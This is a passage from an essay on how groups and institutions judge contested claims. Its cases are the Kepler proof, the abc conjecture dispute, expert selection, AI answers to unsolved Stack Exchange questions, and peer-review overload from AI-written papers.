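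- Those who are wrong know the system well enough to recognise a correct solution when somebody shows it to them.
- Whoever is right has the ability, motivation and time to show them.

A well-known card puzzle meets all four conditions. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other, and the task is to choose the cards that could show the rule is false. The right answer is A and 7, though many people choose A and 4. A vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, but nothing behind the 4 could. Someone who sees this can explain it in a sentence. In a 1998 experiment by David Moshman and Molly Geil, 9 per cent of students working alone chose the right cards, compared with 75 per cent of groups of five or six.

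Laughlin found that on questions of vocabulary or general knowledge, a group member with the correct answer usually needed the support of at least one other member to persuade the group, because members can't work out a word's meaning from rules they share. In disputes about value or taste, the initial majority usually wins.

The refutation of the unit distance conjecture also met all four conditions, so one argument overturned a common belief. Conceptual claims seldom meet even the first condition. Claims about biological mechanisms often fail the second because the group lacks a measurement. The most persuasive member may then win the group over, whether or not they are right.

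### Surprisingly popular answers

A correct minority may also be unable to explain its answer, or may never get the chance. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017), Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a way to find such a minority without discussion. They ask people to give their own answer and predict how others will answer, then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

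One of their questions is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because it is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Imagine 65 people out of 100 say yes and predict, on average, that 80 per cent will agree with them. The other 35 say no, but they know the mistake is common and predict that 70 per cent will say yes. The average prediction is 76.5 per cent yes and 23.5 per cent no. Since 35 per cent actually said no, more than predicted, "no" is the surprisingly popular answer, and it is correct.

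The method made about 21 per cent fewer errors than majority voting across questions that included state capitals, general knowledge, the prices of artworks and doctors' diagnoses of skin lesions. These questions all had known answers, so some respondents could have had good evidence, but on an open problem there may be no informed minority.

The method can also pick the wrong answer when a minority is misinformed. Suppose 100 mathematicians had been polled in 1890 on whether Kempe's proof was sound. Ninety-nine say yes and expect everyone to agree. Heawood says no and expects to be alone. The average prediction for "no" is 0.01 per cent and the actual share is 1 per cent, so the method picks Heawood's answer, which is right. But if the proof had been sound and the one dissenter a crank, the numbers would have been identical and the method would have picked the crank's answer. The method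 is guaranteed to work only if the people who answer reason correctly from a shared picture of how evidence and opinions are related, which a crank does not do.

### The referees of the Kepler proof

Mathematicians do not normally poll each other on proofs. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that they tend to rely on papers by people they know or in journals they trust. A journal in turn relies on a few referees.

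In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more than about 74 per cent of space. The proof, to which his student Samuel Ferguson had contributed, combined about 250 pages of text with three gigabytes of computer programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, gave it to twelve referees. After about four years, their leader, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that they were 99 per cent certain the proof was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. The referees had run out of energy, and the editor told Hales that they would not be able to certify the proof in future either, but the journal still published it.

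The 99 per cent expressed how confident the referees felt, and nobody had calculated it. Further discussion was unlikely to raise it, because they had no practical way to check the programs. Hales therefore started a project to write a formal proof of everything, including the calculations. Computational Complexity (2026) describes his aim as convincing the world that he was right. He and his colleagues corrected errors in the published text as they worked, and they finished in 2014.

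The formal proof succeeded where the referees had failed partly because nobody disagreed about what a complete proof would have to contain. No expert had claimed that a particular step was false. The remaining doubt was whether people and computers had done an enormous amount of routine work correctly, and a proof assistant can remove that doubt.

### The abc dispute

The *abc* conjecture, from 1985, is about whole numbers with no common factor for which *a* + *b* = *c*. It compares *c* with *d*, the product of the different primes that divide *a*, *b* or *c*. For 5 + 7 = 12, the primes are 2, 3, 5 and 7, so *d* is 210, far larger than *c*. For 1 + 8 = 9, the only primes are 2 and 3, so *d* is 6, which is smaller than *c*. The conjecture is that cases like the second are rare, in that for any ε greater than zero, *c* is larger than *d*<sup>1+ε</sup> only finitely many times.

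In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four long papers that he said proved the abc conjecture. They use his own inter-universal Teichmüller theory, which almost nobody else knew. According to Scientific American's *Bizarre Proof to Torment Mathematicians for Years to Come*, Vesselin Dimitrov of Yale could follow many of the individual arguments to some extent but found the overall strategy "totally elusive".

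Within three months of Mochizuki releasing his claimed proof, O'Neil (2012) argued in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved* that he did not have a proof yet. In her view, an argument becomes a proof when it convinces other mathematicians, and its author is responsible for convincing them. That definition confuses acceptance with correctness, since Mochizuki's argument was either valid or not before anyone had read it. But it is sensible to make authors responsible for convincing others, and more so now that AI systems can produce long arguments faster than anyone can read them.

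Mochizuki's strategy uses a curve that mathematicians can attach to each sum *a* + *b* = *c*. The curve has a *height* *h*, a number that grows with the size of *a*, *b* and *c*. In his progress report *On the Formalization of IUT* (2026), Mochizuki says the essential content of his theory is that *h* equals *N* times *h*, for a large number *N*, apart from a small error. If the error is at most *e*, then (*N* − 1)*h* is at most *e*, so *h* is at most *e*/(*N* − 1). Provided the error is small, the height is then too small for *c* to be much larger than *d*.

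In March 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, two German number theorists, spent a week in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki. They concluded that it fails where he derives an inequality called Corollary 3.12. Mochizuki works with several copies of the same objects, and they argued that matching the copies in a consistent way introduces an error so large that the inequality no longer proves anything. Stix called this a "serious, unfixable gap". Mochizuki replied that they had not understood his work.

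Mochizuki's papers appeared in 2021 in a journal published by his own institute. He was the journal's chief editor but took no part in the decision to publish them. Scientific American's *Mathematical Proof That Rocked Number Theory Will Be Published* reports that Mochizuki had not changed his solution in response to the criticism and Scholze had not changed his judgement. By then, several experts said, much of the community considered the matter settled against Mochizuki. The journal and these mathematicians reached opposite verdicts, but neither offered a new argument about the disputed step.

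Kirti Joshi of the University of Arizona took a third position. *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy* (Joshi, 2025) finds a gap in Mochizuki's theory but argues that Joshi's own work fills it. Neither Mochizuki nor Scholze accepts this.

The most useful recent evidence comes from the LANA project, which tried to formalise the disputed part and published its report in July 2026 after two years of work. Its leader, the mathematician Fumiharu Kato, had written a popular book about Mochizuki's theory, so he had no obvious reason to look for faults in it. The project traced the argument to one condition, that certain constructions are compatible. It called this condition "not manifestly false" but could not prove it.

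Woit (2026), in *Various and Sundry*, concludes that LANA found the gap exactly where Scholze and Stix had said it was, and that the journal's refereeing failed. Wolfgang Keller, a reader of Woit's blog, objected that this doesn't quite match the report. LANA agrees that the comparison Scholze and Stix described would ruin the proof, but thinks Mochizuki's argument does not rely on that comparison. LANA's diagnosis therefore differs in detail from Scholze and Stix's, but in both, a necessary step has no proof. This is a reason not to accept the argument, though it doesn't rule out a proof of that step.

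Mochizuki is working on a formal proof too. He regards the logic as simple and wants to use Lean mainly to communicate it. His April 2026 report describes five stages, and his group was then in an early, "skeletal" part of the first. Such a skeleton can show that a conclusion follows from certain assumptions, but the disputed step may be one of them. A complete formal proof of the whole argument would answer the critics, but if the group fails to produce one, Mochizuki can still say that the formalisation is unfinished.

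A formal proof may settle the *abc* conjecture itself. On 7 December 2026 Alpöge announced that he and a colleague, working with Claude, had proved it along with several other famous conjectures in number theory. Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026) reports that the release contained only statements in Lean, with "sorry" in place of every proof. The mathematician Daniel Litt said he expected the proofs shortly. A complete formal proof would show that the conjecture is true, but not that Mochizuki's explanation is right. Mochizuki could then be in the position of Kempe, who correctly claimed that four colours are enough for any map but gave a flawed proof.

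### Choosing between experts

Most people who read about the *abc* dispute can't judge Corollary 3.12, and most mathematicians can't either. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use in this situation: the arguments the experts give, how many other experts agree with each side, assessments of the experts by people able to judge their expertise (including the experts' qualifications), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

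A layperson who can't follow the mathematics can still learn something from an exchange of arguments, for example by noticing who answers objections and who repeats the original claim. Scholze and Stix named a specific step, and LANA asked for a proof of a specific condition and did not get one. This counts against Mochizuki, but Goldman warns that a quick and confident debater may only be better at debating.

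Counting experts is less useful than it seems, because a supporter adds evidence only to the extent that they would probably have noticed a mistake. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he tells them. A thousand followers add nothing to the guru's word, because they would have agreed with him even if he had been wrong. The same test applies to critics. Many mathematicians who doubt the *abc* proof have not read it and rely on Scholze and Stix, so their doubts are not independent evidence against it.

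Qualifications and track records give little reason to believe one side over the other. Scholze won a Fields Medal in 2018, and Mochizuki had proved an important conjecture of Alexander Grothendieck's in the 1990s. It helps more to consider the interests of those making the judgements. Publication in a journal from Mochizuki's own institute is weaker support than publication in an unconnected journal would have been, and doubts from Kato's sympathetic group carry more weight than the same doubts from a rival.

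Even someone who can't follow the proof can see that the evidence as a whole favours the critics. But that evidence can go out of date, because experts stop examining the question. Woit says the specialists he used to consult told him long ago that they would spend no more time on it, and he calls his current view a non-expert opinion.

A layperson judging a claim from an AI company has some of the same evidence. The company has an obvious interest in the result, and its system may have a track record on similar problems. Agreement among several AI models is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of people who reached their views separately, because models often share errors. If the company releases a formal proof, the best evidence may be that outsiders with no stake in the company have checked it.

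### AI answers to unsolved questions

In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a community can evaluate AI answers when no correct answer is known. They began with about three million unanswered questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. Automatic rules kept questions that were at least two years old and had attracted many views and votes. AI models then removed those that seemed vague or easy, and human reviewers chose the final 500. The subjects include mathematics, physics, computing, history and science fiction.

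An AI model screens the answers before people see them. It works out what question an answer would fit and compares that with the real question, then checks the facts and logic, then judges whether the answer is correct. It repeats each check three times, and the answer must pass every time.

Nie and colleagues tested such screening on 500 difficult exam questions with known answers. When they simply asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to judge answers, it accepted 91 per cent of the correct ones, but only 13 per cent of the answers it accepted were correct. The most selective system required two models to agree. Of the answers it accepted, 40 per cent were correct, but it rejected three-quarters of the correct answers. More rounds of checking did not reliably help.

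The best model produced answers that passed the screening for only 15 per cent of the unsolved questions. Across all the models, 144 questions had an answer that passed. People with relevant expertise, or those who had originally asked the question, were able to check answers to 91 of these and accepted 10 (about 11 per cent), six of them in mathematics. Many of the other answers they checked cited nonexistent references that the screening had missed.

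These were models from 2025, and current ones would probably do much better. There are no reference answers for checking the ten accepted answers, so some may be wrong. The project keeps the questions, answers and reviews on a public website where others can challenge a verdict. This helps only if qualified people read them, and 53 of the 144 questions were still awaiting review when Nie and colleagues reported their results, because, they explained, checking everything was beyond their expertise.

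### More claims than reviewers can check

A community that judges each claim fairly well can still publish many unsound ones. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 new claims are sound, and that reviewers accept 90 per cent of sound claims and 10 per cent of unsound ones. They accept 90 sound claims and 90 of the 900 unsound ones, so half of what they accept is unsound. Avestimehr and colleagues describe this as the contamination trap. To escape it, reviewers have to become stricter as the share of sound claims falls.

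The calculation also assumes that reviewers read everything. According to Xena, nearly 400 of the papers in OpenAI's October release had no Lean code, so people can check them only by reading or formalising them.

An AI checker could remove some mistakes before a human reviewer sees them. *The Verification Bottleneck*, a paper on trust in AI-driven science, reports that current AI detects only 21 per cent of errors in manuscripts. This matches the best result on SPOT, a 2025 benchmark of 83 published papers containing 91 errors serious enough to require a correction or retraction. OpenAI's o3 model found 21.1 per cent of those errors, but only about 6 per cent of the problems it reported matched a known error. That result is already old. In November 2026, AI models helped readers find specific problems in Masullo's 940-page draft within hours.

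Even so, a filter that performed only at the old figure would help little. If an AI removed 21 per cent of the 900 unsound claims and no sound ones, the remaining 711 unsound claims would reach the reviewers, who would accept about 71. The unsound share of accepted claims would fall only from 50 to 44 per cent. It would fall even less if the AI mostly caught mistakes that the reviewers would have caught anyway.

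Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, traces the problem to plausible papers becoming easier to write. Such a paper used to take expertise and months of work, which discouraged many people from submitting bad ones. AI has removed much of that work without making papers much easier to check. Ma doubts that better AI alone will solve this, because journals also receive papers from people who use worse systems or don't care whether their results are right. Reviewers have started using AI as well, and Ma cites a report in *Nature* that AI had written 21 per cent of the reviews for a major AI conference.

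Some institutions have responded by making submission more demanding. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, adopted experimental rules for 2027. Its programme committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Under the new rules, each author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each needs a video of an author explaining the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

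The limit reduces the load directly, and public names put an author's reputation at risk. The video usefully tests whether somebody understands the argument, but it doesn't show that the argument is correct. Kempe, for example, could have explained his flawed proof very well in a video. Submissions still rose under the rules, from about 800 at each of the two previous conferences to 1,665 on the public list for 2027, as of November 2026. There might have been even more without the rules.

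Another response is *triage*, or deciding which claims deserve careful checking. *The Verification Bottleneck* proposes combining prediction markets, statistical thresholds and software that flags unusual results. In a prediction market, people bet on an outcome, and the price indicates how likely they think it is. Markets have predicted replication fairly well, getting 73 per cent of outcomes right across four projects in which researchers bet on whether 103 published findings would replicate. But those researchers knew that somebody would soon repeat the studies and settle the bets. People have less reason to bet carefully on an explanation that nobody plans to test.

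The same paper proposes checking claims in several stages and labelling each claim with how much checking it has passed. In the example with 1,000 claims, a second group of equally good reviewers could examine only the 180 that the first group accepted. If their errors were independent of the first group's, they would accept 81 sound claims and 9 unsound ones, so 90 per cent of the claims that passed both stages would be sound. The second stage would add 180 reviews and lose nine more sound claims. If the second group had exactly the same blind spots as the first, all 90 unsound claims among the 180 would pass again. The labels are useful in either case, because readers can see which claims have passed only one stage and avoid building on them yet.

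Ma would instead make each paper easier to check. Authors usually know which evidence supports which claim, but they write these connections up as continuous prose, and every reader has to work them out again. Ma proposes that authors also publish a *blueprint*, a diagram showing which of the paper's claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions support or contradict each other. The idea comes from Lean projects, where similar diagrams let many people work on separate parts of a long proof. Ma has built a prototype for research in general.

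A blueprint takes the author time to make once, but it can save time for every reader. If it takes ten hours to make and saves each reader one hour, it is worth making for a paper with 50 readers but not for one with five. Outside mathematics, nothing guarantees that its connections are right. An AI could link a claim to irrelevant evidence as easily as it could write a misleading paragraph, but a reviewer who doubted the link could examine it without reading the rest of the paper.
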